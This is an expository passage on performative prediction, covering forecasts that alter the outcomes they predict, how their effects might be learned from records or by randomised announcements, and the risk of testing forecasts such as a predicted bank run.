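It may not be possible to learn the reactions from past records either. If a school's early-warning system gives the highest dropout risks to students who are already struggling, the effects of the warning and the struggles are hard to separate. *Performative Prediction* (2023) surveys this problem and notes that researchers need a record of the predictions as well as the outcomes. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, identify three situations in which researchers can learn the effect from the data: when the predictions include some randomness, when the model that made them was overparameterised (more flexible than the data required), and when the predictions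 are limited to separate values, such as "high" and "low".

Randomising would require some false announcements. For example, telling the founder 0.6 would make the true chance 0.54. Randomising would also take many similar start-ups, since each provides only one outcome. There are 5,151 possible intervals with endpoints at whole percentage points, counting single numbers. If Heitzig's two conditions for the simple interval hold, the software needs only the baseline and the reactions to 101 single numbers. Testing some of those numbers could still be dangerous. Finding out how depositors would react to a 90 per cent forecast of a bank run could mean publishing that forecast, which in the newspaper example would make a run 90 per cent likely.
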